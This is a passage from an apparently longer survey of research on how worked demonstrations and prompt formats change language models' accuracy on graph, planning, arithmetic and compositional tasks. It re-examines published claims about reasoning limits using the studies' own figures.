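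If the model records positions incorrectly, repeating the strategy in the prompt is unlikely to help, but a prompt that makes each step easier might. Raju and Netrapalli found such a prompt for multiplication. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and the powers of x mark each digit's place. With this prompt, Flash multiplied long numbers more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

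## Graph and block-stacking problems larger than the examples

Most of the experiments on puzzles of increasing size kept the demonstrations fixed or left them out. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 varied them to test whether a model can learn a procedure from a few examples and apply it to harder problems. Two of the studies concluded that models often can't, and the third drew that conclusion only for open-source models. In several cases, though, the demonstrations didn't show the part of the procedure needed to solve the harder problems.

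### Eight kinds of graph problem

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some of them. Wang, Feng and colleagues introduced NLGraph, a benchmark that describes graphs in plain text, in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (2023). They tested text-davinci-003, the successor to the model Kojima and colleagues used, on 5,902 problems.

The simplest tasks are to decide whether a path connects two nodes, to decide whether the graph contains a cycle (a closed loop), and to find the shortest path between two nodes. The other five are:

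- topological sort: put the nodes in an order that respects every rule of the form "A before B"
- maximum flow: find how much can pass through a network whose edges have limited capacity
- bipartite matching: give as many applicants as possible a job they want, with one job each
- Hamilton path: find a route that visits every node exactly once
- graph neural network: replace the two numbers at each node with the sums of its neighbors' numbers

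Difficulty levels depend mainly on the number of nodes. Few-shot prompts had four demonstrations for connectivity and cycles, one for the neural network task and five for the rest. The table shows percent accuracy on the tasks where demonstrations helped most clearly.

| Task and level | Nodes | No demonstrations | Answers only | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, easy | 5–10 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
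| Connectivity, medium | 11–25 | 72.8 | 83.8 | 82.2 |
| Connectivity, hard | 26–35 | 63.4 | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| Cycle, easy | 5–10 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| Cycle, medium | 11–25 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
| Cycle, hard | 26–35 | 50.0 | 61.0 | 53.3 |
| Shortest path, easy | 5–10 | 29.4 | 31.1 | 63.9 |
| Shortest path, hard | 11–20 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| Graph neural network | 5–15 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.0 |

As difficulty increased, the gain from answer-only demonstrations grew from 9.9 to 13.2 points on connectivity problems but shrank from 30 to 11 points on cycle problems. Half of the cycle problems contain a cycle, so the model's zero-shot score of exactly 50% at every difficulty level suggests that it always gave the same answer. Part of the gain on these problems may come from getting the model to use both answers.

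The connectivity gain also depended on the kind of graph. Wang and colleagues made 120 problems about whether the two ends of a chain are connected, where the answer is always yes, and 120 about whether nodes in separate dense clusters are connected, where it is always no. Worked demonstrations lowered accuracy on the chains from 51.7% to 40.8% and raised it on the clusters from 60.8% to 85.0%. Much of the change looks like a shift towards answering "no", although average accuracy over the two sets rose by about 7 points.

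On Hamilton path and matching, few-shot prompts scored 1.00 to 10.48 points below zero-shot prompts. Given the number of problems at each level, the largest loss must be 22 of the 210 hard matching problems, which is hard to attribute to chance. The smallest is only two or three problems. Adding more demonstrations for Hamilton path did not help. Wang and colleagues conclude that models fail to learn from demonstrations when a problem involves hundreds of reasoning steps, and that they may even be distracted by them.

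### Solutions shown without the search

A Hamilton path through 20 nodes has only 19 moves. The hundreds of steps come from searching for the path, and the demonstrations probably contained no search. The printed transcripts omit the demonstrations, but GPT-4's replies to two Hamilton problems follow the same format, which it probably copied from them. Each reply picks a starting node, notes that the node has an unvisited neighbor, moves there, and repeats this until the path is complete.

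In one of these replies, GPT-4 invented an edge instead of backtracking. The graph has five nodes and the edges 1–3, 1–2, 4–3, 2–0, 0–4 and 0–1. GPT-4 went from node 0 to 1, then 3, then 4. It was stuck there because it still had to reach node 2 but had already visited both neighbors of node 4. A solver that knew how to search would have gone back and tried 0, 2, 1, 3, 4. GPT-4 instead wrote that node 4 is connected to node 2, which is false, and finished the path.

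Matching has the same problem. In one example, GPT-4 gave applicant 0 the only job that applicant 2 wanted, although applicant 0 had three other options. It matched three people with jobs when it could have matched four. The reply listed who wanted what and then the assignments, with no step for revising an early choice.

The missing search can't explain all of the failures, however. Suppose a solver always moves to a random unvisited neighbor and never makes a mistake. If each pair of nodes has an edge with probability q, the solver gets stuck with probability (1 − q)ᵏ when k unvisited nodes remain. On a graph with n nodes, it completes the path with probability

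[1 − (1 − q)] × [1 − (1 − q)²] × … × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹]

The hard Hamilton path problems use graphs with 11 to 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.4 or 0.6. On random graphs like these, the simple rule of always moving to an unvisited neighbor finds a Hamilton path about 14% of the time at 0.4 and 45% at 0.6. Wang and colleagues kept only graphs that have a Hamilton path, which can only raise these rates. With worked demonstrations, text-davinci-003 solved just 8% of the hard problems. It probably broke the simple rule by revisiting nodes or inventing edges, as GPT-4 did.

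Wang and colleagues also put a description of a suitable algorithm before the demonstrations. On Hamilton path, accuracy with the description was 36.7% on easy problems and 7.5% on hard ones, compared with 40.0% and 8.0% without it. A better test of the alternative explanation would be a demonstration that reaches a dead end and shows how to back out of it.

For shortest paths, the demonstrations seemed to contain a complete method, but one that becomes impractical on larger graphs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both began their replies by listing "all the paths" between the two nodes, then chose the one with the lowest total. This is manageable with five nodes, but a random 20-node graph, at the higher density the benchmark uses for hard problems, has over a million such paths on average. Standard algorithms avoid listing paths by tracking the shortest distance found so far to each node. The gain may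 therefore have fallen from 34.5 points to 8.5 as much because of the method in the examples as because of the model's limits.

The neural network task fits this explanation too. Wang and colleagues count it among the complex tasks, but it requires only a fixed series of sums, with no search. One worked demonstration raised accuracy from zero to 31%.

### Stacking blocks, with general and specific advice

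Blocksworld is a planning problem in which a solver moves blocks one at a time to reach a given arrangement. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati used it in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) to test whether models learn an algorithm from worked examples. They focused on an easy version in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order stated. The examples had stacks of two or three blocks, and the 261 test problems had three to twenty.

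The prompts ranged from general to specific. The most general one added "let's think step by step". The "progression proof" prompt explained why each move in an example plan was legal, an approach that would apply to any planning problem written in the same formal language. The "universal algorithm" prompt showed how to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks, a method that solves any Blocksworld problem. The stacking prompt covered only the easy version. An even narrower prompt covered stacks in alphabetical order, and Stechly and colleagues tested it on problems of that kind. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 261 problems.

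| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Plans for varied problems, no reasoning | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Plans for stacking problems, no reasoning | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking prompt with reasoning | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

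Stechly and colleagues report that accuracy dropped sharply with every prompt they used as the stacks grew larger than those in the examples. They conclude that the models did not learn a general procedure, and suggest that the models instead matched patterns in the examples. They also report that only the most specific prompt kept close to the full improvement.

The table only partly supports this. The universal algorithm prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 3.8% to 51.3%, even though its examples started from arbitrary arrangements of blocks and the test problems did not. With Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was 12.6 points higher with this prompt than with the stacking prompt. With GPT-4-Turbo, the two prompts differed by only nine problems solved, which could be chance.

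Whether demonstrations explain how to choose each move seems to matter more than how narrow they are. The progression proof shows only that each move is allowed, and it helped very little or did harm. The universal algorithm and the stacking prompt both show how to choose the next move. Similarly, a finished Hamilton path doesn't show how to search for one.

The decline with height is also weaker evidence than it appears. If the problems were spread evenly over the 18 heights, a model with a constant 94.8% chance of placing each block after the first correctly would match GPT-4's average of 59.3%, and its accuracy would still fall from 90% at three blocks to 36% at twenty. An evaluator would need to show that accuracy fell faster than this, which is hard with only 14 or 15 problems per height, because a measured score of 50% has a margin of error of about 26 points either way.

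### Do the errors just add up?

Stechly and colleagues reject this objection for a different task, in which GPT-4-Turbo simplified nested arithmetic expressions whose intermediate results are all single digits. GPT-4-Turbo and four other models got all 118 possible one-step calculations of this kind right. Even with worked demonstrations, though, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the full expressions fell as they grew longer. Stechly and colleagues argue that because the model could do every step, errors in the steps could not have accumulated, so it must have failed to learn the algorithm.

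The argument is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo knew the arithmetic. But a step in a long expression also requires finding the innermost brackets, replacing them with the result and copying everything else correctly. The models did none of this in the one-step test. Errors in these operations could accumulate even if the model never miscalculated.

The wording of the arithmetic prompt also mattered. Telling the model that all the intermediate answers were single digits raised its accuracy with worked demonstrations from 50.4% to 69.3%. The extra sentence gives the model a way to notice some mistakes, though it doesn't teach the algorithm.

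In one of two other tasks from the original chain-of-thought study, a model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each flipped it or left it alone. Wei and colleagues had tested at most four people. With their demonstrations, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four people, and its accuracy did not fall below 90% until there were 31. Stechly and colleagues note that the task takes little more than counting, but the procedure still carried over to much longer problems.

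The other task is to join the last letters of a list of words. Worked demonstrations raised accuracy from 10.0% to 51.1%, but the improvement disappeared on long lists. The answers still contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Demonstrations with incorrect reasoning did almost as well, at 48.2%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning without demonstrations gave 52.5%. On this task, the examples evidently taught the model little it couldn't already do.

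In other studies, for example on long addition, demonstrations that spell out more of the work have helped models solve problems longer than the ones demonstrated. The results from Stechly and colleagues therefore apply only to the prompts and models they tested, and don't rule out teaching an algorithm with demonstrations.

### Examples easier or harder than the question

*NPHardEval* (2023) proposes a test of whether a model learns from demonstrations or mimics them. The benchmark has nine tasks with ten difficulty levels each, and the experiment used two of the tasks. One is to sort a list of numbers and find the position of a target. The other is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Each few-shot prompt had five examples, either at the same level as the question or one to five levels easier or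 harder.

The hypothesis is that a model that has learned the method should benefit equally from examples of any difficulty, because the method is always the same. A model that benefits only from examples at least as hard as the question is recognizing and applying patterns, and one that benefits only from examples of the same difficulty as the question is copying.

The table gives weighted accuracy, in percent, for some of the twelve models. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.

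| Task and model | No examples | Four levels easier | Same level | Four levels harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted list, GPT-4 Turbo | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Sorted list, Claude 2 | 44.5 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| Sorted list, Yi-34b | 62.0 | 9.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 |
| Edit distance, GPT-4 Turbo | 53.6 | 55.6 | 51.8 | 53.8 |
| Edit distance, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.8 | 36.7 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Edit distance, Yi-34b | 16.6 | 0.0 | 28.2 | 24.7 |
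| Edit distance, Phi-2 | 0.9 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 0.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and the other closed-source models each scored about the same whether the examples were easy or hard, which *NPHardEval* takes as a sign that they learned the method. Open-source models such as Yi-34b and Mistral-7b did better with harder examples than with easier ones, which the paper takes as a sign of mimicry.

Steady scores are poor evidence that a model learned from the examples when the examples make no difference to its score, because a model that ignored them would also have steady scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored perfectly on the sorted list without any examples, and its edit-distance score was about the same with most sets of examples as with none.

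Claude 2 improved on the sorted list, but the scorer couldn't parse 26% of its answers when the prompt had no examples, compared with at most 7.5% when it had them. Much of the gain could therefore come from better formatting. GPT-3.5 Turbo on edit distance is a cleaner case because the scorer could parse every answer. Its score rose by 24.6 points with examples of the same difficulty and by less with much easier ones.

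Even that comparison probably understates the gain from easier examples. The zero-shot score covers all ten levels, but the easier examples appeared only with questions from the upper levels, because a level-3 question, for instance, has no examples four levels below it.

Yi-34b's score on the sorted list collapsed with examples four or five levels easier than the questions, mainly because the scorer could read only 8 of its 110 answers. The weights imply that all eight were correct. Its score of zero on edit distance is better evidence of mimicry because every answer was readable, but those questions may have been too hard for it whatever examples it was given. Phi-2, by contrast, benefited from easier examples on the same task and scored almost nothing with much harder ones, which doesn't fit any of the three patterns in the hypothesis.

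### One example at the right length

A more controlled comparison keeps the questions the same and changes only the length of the examples. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *BDH-CQ* with a specialized model of 150 million parameters. BDH-CQ solves small colored-grid puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of grids. It reads the demonstrations into a recurrent memory and produces the answer without writing intermediate steps.

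In one family of puzzles, the rule is to sort bars from shortest to tallest. The examples had two to four bars. The model was almost always right when the question had up to five bars. With two guesses allowed, it solved 29 of 36 grids with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight.

Engdahl and colleagues ran a second test with 24 eight-bar grids. When all the examples were short, the model solved none of them. When one example also had eight bars, it solved 12 on its first guess and 13 with two guesses. An evaluator who used only short examples would have seen the model fail every problem, even though it could solve half of them.

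The longer example may have helped simply by showing the model how large the answer should be, since it was the same length as the test problems. In the earlier test, only 3 of the 24 eight-bar outputs had the right dimensions. The model still failed on about half of the grids, so Engdahl and colleagues conclude that it also has trouble carrying out a long sort.

In another family, the model had to recolor cells that were inside every one of several nested frames. With five frames, adding an example of the same depth raised the number solved within two guesses from 19 to 24 out of 24, but the number solved on the first guess rose only from 15 to 16. The model did not need longer examples to copy a pattern or extend a line to the edge. It solved all 96 of those test grids, most of which had more copies or greater distances than the examples. So even a single model can generalize further from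 small examples on some operations than on others.

### When more demonstrations move the prompt away from training

Examples can also be as long as the question and still be unlike anything in the model's training. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small transformers from scratch on short pieces of longer chains, in which each letter's value depends on the previous letter's. One training text might show that B is A plus 1, and another that C is B plus 2. The models then had to write out the complete chain, which never appeared in training.

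Without demonstrations, the models almost never named the right letters in order, but they calculated the next value almost perfectly when the researchers supplied the preceding steps. The models could therefore apply every rule, but failed to choose which one to apply next. One worked demonstration showed them the order, and accuracy on complete chains rose sharply.

In several set-ups, accuracy peaked at one demonstration and then fell, for example when the complete chains had eight or ten letters and the pieces in training had at most three. Yin and Wang explain that the first demonstration already gives the full order, so a second or third adds no useful information. Each extra demonstration also adds another long chain to the prompt, while the training prompts held only short pieces. The decline disappeared when they tested the same models on chains closer to the training length, which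 supports this explanation.

These models are far smaller than commercial ones and were trained only on artificial data, so the result may not apply to GPT-4 or its successors. But it shows how adding correct, relevant demonstrations of the right length can lower accuracy even when reasoning ability is unchanged. An evaluator who tried only three or four demonstrations could underestimate how much a single demonstration helps.

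### Planning and graph problems since 2025

In the 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues, reasoning models' accuracy on a version of Blocksworld also fell to zero as the number of blocks grew. The decline with size that Stechly and colleagues found therefore occurs even in models that don't need demonstrations to reason at length. As with the Tower of Hanoi, the decline may result largely from small errors accumulating.

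A newer planning test covers single steps separately from the search over plans. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on 1,040 questions of eight types. Some types are about single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others are about what can happen over many possible plans, such as whether a certain fact could ever become true (reachability) or what must be true at some point in every successful plan (landmarks).

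Huang and colleagues compared few-shot prompts that showed only answers with ones that showed worked reasoning, and turned on the models' thinking mode only with the worked reasoning. Larger models and longer reasoning did better on single steps, but hardly any better on reachability and landmarks. Because the demonstrations and the thinking mode changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

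They also gave the models files to record the states still to explore, the states already visited and the dead ends. The Hamilton path demonstrations seem to have lacked this kind of bookkeeping. For seven of the eight models that could use the files properly, overall accuracy was no higher than with ordinary reasoning. So a missing search procedure is unlikely to be the whole explanation for these models, and Wang and colleagues may be partly right that demonstrations help less on problems with large searches.

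However, these failures don't yet establish a reasoning limit. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own stated judgments were right 50% of the time. The models had some relevant information that their answers didn't reflect, so another elicitation method might do better. Explicitly prompting for reachability and landmark reasoning helped most of the Qwen models on these questions but lowered the scores of all three Gemma models.

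How well models handle larger graph problems depends on whether they may write code. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced GraphGym, which has 202 tasks with graphs of 10 to 10,000 nodes. About a quarter of the tasks are single problems, and the rest combine two to four. When models reason in text alone, accuracy still falls steeply as the graphs grow. Qwen2.5-72B scored 31.7% with 10 nodes and 0.5% with 10,000, which takes a prompt of roughly 117,000 tokens. That model dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

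When models can write code, they come close to solving all of the classical graph tasks, such as shortest paths, because a few lines can call a standard library. So a low score in text alone can come from trouble carrying out a known algorithm step by step, which is also an issue in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi.

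## Long addition and other tasks where rewritten demonstrations worked

In Blocksworld, prompts that showed how to choose each move worked much better than finished plans. Three other studies gave the same models both ordinary demonstrations and rewritten ones. The ordinary demonstrations barely helped on the harder problems, but the rewritten ones raised accuracy, in one case from 16% to nearly 100%.

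### Addition with every carry written out

Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, tested whether demonstrations could teach OpenAI's Codex to add long numbers. The examples were 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145, so no answer in the prompt had more than five digits. The test problems had answers of 2 to 19 digits.

An ordinary worked demonstration splits the second number into parts:

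128 + 367 = 128 + 300 + 67 = 428 + 67 = 495

The rewritten demonstration, which Zhou, Nova and colleagues call an algorithmic prompt, goes through the columns from right to left and shows every index and carry. In the table, FN and SN are the remaining digits of the first and second numbers, A is the answer so far, C is the carry, and % gives the remainder after division. FN[3] is the third digit of FN.

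| Digits left | Current digits and carry | Calculation | Answer so far | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FN = [1,2,8], SN = [3,6,7] | FN[3] = 8, SN[3] = 7, C[3] = 0 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, 15 % 10 = 5 | A = [5] | C[2] = (15 − 5)/10 = 1 |
| FN = [1,2], SN = [3,6] | FN[2] = 2, SN[2] = 6, C[2] = 1 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, 9 % 10 = 9 | A = [9,5] | C[1] = (9 − 9)/10 = 0 |
| FN = [1], SN = [3] | FN[1] = 1, SN[1] = 3, C[1] = 0 | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, 4 % 10 = 4 | A = [4,9,5] | C[0] = (4 − 4)/10 = 0 |

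The original puts these steps into sentences and adds the length of each list and the condition for stopping.

With ordinary demonstrations, accuracy fell as the numbers grew, but it stayed close to perfect with the algorithmic prompt. The reported error rates imply that Codex solved about 96% of all the addition problems with that prompt. For each of four tasks, the table gives accuracy in percent at one long problem length. Parity means deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, so guessing gives 50%.

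| Task | Longest answer or list shown | Length tested | Best ordinary prompt | Algorithmic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 | 19 | 9.5 | 90.5 |
| Subtraction | 5 | 14 | 16.7 | 65.6 |
| Multiplication, one number below 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 79.7 |
| Parity | 8 | 20 | 50.0 | 95.0 |

The ordinary demonstration never shows how to get from 428 + 67 to 495, and with 19-digit numbers each intermediate sum like this is a long addition in itself. An evaluator with only the ordinary results would have had good reason to think that Codex couldn't add 19-digit numbers, even though the demonstration had left out the hard part.

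A prompt that listed the digits and carries without explaining them still did extremely poorly. In 182 + 376, for example, the units column carries 0 and the tens column carries 1. A model could conclude from this that a carry occurs when a sum exceeds 9, or that the second column always carries. Adding the calculation behind each carry improved performance considerably.

To check that Codex was following the demonstrated steps, Zhou, Nova and colleagues put mistakes into them, such as 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 when the digits were 8 and 7. Accuracy fell slightly when a few steps had mistakes and to almost zero when every step did. These demonstrations seem to have taught Codex a procedure, unlike the BIG-Bench Hard demonstrations, which worked nearly as well with nonsensical steps.

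Codex still made errors, mostly in copying. It never got a single-column sum wrong, but in more than half of its failed problems it miscopied the remaining digits of the second number. Most errors came early, when the lists of remaining digits were longest. So a 19-digit addition has both more steps and harder steps than a 5-digit one.

### Running out of room and mixing skills

The algorithmic prompt uses a lot of text. Codex could handle about 8,000 tokens, including the prompt and its answer, and it began to reach that limit beyond 19 digits. When Zhou, Nova and colleagues extended the method to adding several numbers, and to multiplication by repeated addition, many answers were cut off. On the problems that fit, the algorithmic prompt did far better than ordinary demonstrations. Restarting Codex from its last completed step recovered some of the answers that had been cut off.

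The detailed steps also interfered with other reasoning. Zhou, Nova and colleagues tested Codex on 108 GSM8K word problems that need only addition, using a prompt with the addition procedure in some of its worked examples. Codex got much worse at working out what to add when told to use the procedure, but the same prompt did little harm when Codex was told to calculate directly.

They then used one copy of the model to set up each problem and another to do the additions. On about 50 word problems with larger numbers, this raised the share of correct additions from 61.9% to 98.4% and the share of correct answers from 27.4% to 55.8%. The share of problems set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%. This drop is only about six problems and could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the earlier interference.

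### Breaking a command into shorter ones

SCAN is a test in which a model translates commands into sequences of actions, such as "jump left" into TURN LEFT, JUMP. SCAN's length split tests models on commands with longer action sequences than those in the training examples.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2023), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a two-stage method on the SCAN benchmark. In the first stage, eight demonstrations show how to break up a command. For example, "look opposite right thrice after walk" becomes "look opposite right", "look opposite right thrice" and "walk". In the second stage, the model translates these pieces in order and then the full command, with its earlier translations in the prompt.

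On the length split, Codex scored 16.7% with answer-only demonstrations, 16.2% with ordinary worked ones and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. The ordinary worked prompt contained the same 14 translation examples as the least-to-most prompt, so the gain came from breaking up the command and solving the pieces in order. All the prompts used a short notation for repeated actions, which a script expanded afterwards, so Codex never had to write out the longest sequences.

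Zhou, Schärli and colleagues give only overall scores for SCAN, but they report results by list length for the task of joining the last letters of the words in a list. The table shows Codex's accuracy in percent on 500 lists of each length. The prompt had two demonstrations, one with a two-word list and one with a three-word list.

| Words in the list | Answers only | Ordinary worked demonstrations | Least-to-most |
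|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

Both methods use the same two lists, "think, machine" and "think, machine, learning". The ordinary demonstration works out the second answer from scratch. The least-to-most version adds "g" to the first answer, "ke", to get "keg", which shows how to extend any list by one word. The least-to-most version's advantage grew from about 10 percentage points at four words to 42 at twelve. If errors on each word are independent, the error rate per word at twelve words was about 9% with the ordinary demonstration and 2.5% with least-to-most.

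Adding ordinary demonstrations helped much less. With eight of them, accuracy at twelve words was 38.4%. An evaluator who varied only the number of examples would have wrongly concluded that demonstrations could do little more to improve accuracy on long lists.

Least-to-most prompting helped less on GSM8K. With one two-step demonstration, overall accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%, though accuracy on problems of five or more steps rose from 39.1% to 45.2%. Each word problem needs its own breakdown, whereas a list of words always breaks up in the same way. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues found that Codex could solve almost all the problems it had failed once they wrote the breakdowns by hand.

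### When examples of the parts hurt the whole

Demonstrating each part of a task separately might seem to be another way to break it up. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that this can make performance worse. They tested twelve open-weight models on nine tasks that each combine two simple skills. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words":

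- opposites only: * Dry Lie → Wet Stand
- swap only: Sad Less # → Less Sad
- both: * Rich Humble # → Proud Poor

Each prompt contained a shuffled mixture of all three kinds of example and a question that required both skills. More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the single skills usually hurt. When the number of examples of each single skill rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of one model, Llama-13B, fell by 7.5 points.

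The models often applied only one of the skills. With more opposites-only examples, a larger share of answers changed the words to their opposites but did not swap them. The models seemed to match the question to any example with a similar sign, without recognizing that it needed two operations in order.

Adding the intermediate result to the combined examples did not fix this. Given "* Grow Respect #", a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #", but when it swapped the words it also replaced them with their opposites again, and answered "Respect Grow".

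Liu, Xu and colleagues then rewrote every example as a three-step sequence, with question marks for the missing steps:

| Example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites only | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand | ??? |
| Swap only | ??? | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Both | * Rich Humble # | Poor Proud # | Proud Poor |

With 30 examples of each single skill and two of the combined task, average accuracy over the twelve models was 63.6% without intermediate steps, 66.7% with ordinary steps and 73.4% with numbered steps. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, rose from 71.2% to 77.6% and then 87.5%. But Llama-3.3-70B did slightly better with ordinary steps than with numbered ones, and Llama-2-7B did best with no steps.

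The models had therefore failed partly because the prompt did not show where each skill belonged. But the numbered steps supply that information, so the improvement does not show that the models can work out the order themselves.

### Long multiplication as a claimed limit

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument for a reasoning limit in this area. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Its accuracy was only 4% for two four-digit numbers, as Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Accuracy*.

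Worked demonstrations of long multiplication improved accuracy on smaller problems, but the gain shrank to zero as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems using numbers of up to four digits, but excluding problems where both numbers had four digits. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on written-out steps gave the same pattern. They conclude that producing text one token at a time is a fundamental obstacle that step-by-step instructions cannot remove.

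They support this with a theorem based on the same formula as for the growing puzzles, in which a constant error rate per step drives accuracy towards zero as the number of steps grows. The theorem sets no particular value for the error rate. Cutting it from 1% to 0.01% would raise the length of problem that a model solves half the time from 69 steps to about 6,900, so a better prompt or better training can raise the limit substantially without contradicting the theorem.

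The experiments also tested only certain ways of writing out the steps. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that other ways might work better, and the algorithmic prompt had already worked better for Codex. It was tested on different multiplication problems, but those with seven-digit answers included products of three-digit and four-digit numbers.

### What later training and newer models changed

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave less than 1% accuracy, and a larger network did no better. A method called implicit chain of thought gave 100%. It begins with examples that show every step, then removes a few more steps in each round of training until only the question and answer remain.

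The successful network had only two layers, so the other network's failure was not due to its architecture. Bai and colleagues found that ordinary training got stuck on the middle digits of the answer, which depend on many pairs of digits and on carries from earlier columns. Training the network to track a running sum also solved the problem. But they tested the network on numbers of the same length as in training, so the result does not refute Dziri and colleagues' other finding, that training on short products did not carry over to longer ones.

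*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line. When the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. That network is not a standard language model, but it shows how much a task's difficulty can depend on how it is presented.

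Newer commercial models can multiply much longer numbers. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told AIhub that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered correctly in all 35 attempts in *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test with seven multiplication problems of up to nine digits by nine digits. The test has only one problem of each size, and the largest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is memorable enough that the models may have seen the answer in training.

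No model had been marked correct on that product in the same test in May 2025. But the answer key was wrong because JavaScript had rounded it, so the scorer may have rejected correct answers.

Models still make mistakes on small products when they have to answer at once. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, told GPT-5.2 to reply with only a number. It was right on every product of numbers up to 126 but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. This shows where the first error occurred, but not how accurate the model is on three-digit numbers. Small models fail more broadly. In *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), Qwen3.5-2B answered 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit problems correctly when limited to ten tokens.

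Models can still fail at long addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for just the sum of two numbers of up to 100 digits, and accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most errors came from misaligning the two numbers or mishandling a carry, and the algorithmic prompt spells out how to do both steps. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts without finding a much better one, and they argue that an intelligent system should not depend on the form of the prompt when the intent is clear. That is a reasonable standard for reliability, but a model that fails it may still be able to add long numbers with a suitable procedure.

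A single attempt can also hide differences between models. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a set of addition and multiplication problems. Models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once.

### Finding a method and carrying it out

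A single working prompt refutes the claim that no prompt would help, because that claim covers every possible prompt. Codex's 90.5% accuracy on 19-digit addition refutes it for that task, however many other prompts failed. How much of the solution the prompt supplied determines what else a success shows.

| What the prompt supplies | What the model still has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A request to think step by step | Find a method and carry it out | GSM8K with one added sentence |
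| Examples of how to break up similar problems | Break up the new problem and solve the parts | SCAN with least-to-most prompting |
| A breakdown of the problem itself | Solve the parts | GSM8K with a breakdown written by hand |
| Every operation of the method | Apply the operations accurately | Addition with the algorithmic prompt |

With the algorithmic prompt, Codex could carry out a long procedure, but the prompt contained the whole method, so the result does not show that Codex could have devised one. This hardly matters for addition, since the method is in many textbooks, but it matters much more for an unfamiliar problem, where finding the method may be most of the work.

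Failures can also show which part of a task is hard. When models fail at the Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm in the prompt, they probably have trouble carrying it out. On GSM8K, Codex solved almost all the problems it had failed once it was given a breakdown written by hand, so its trouble there was mostly in finding the steps.

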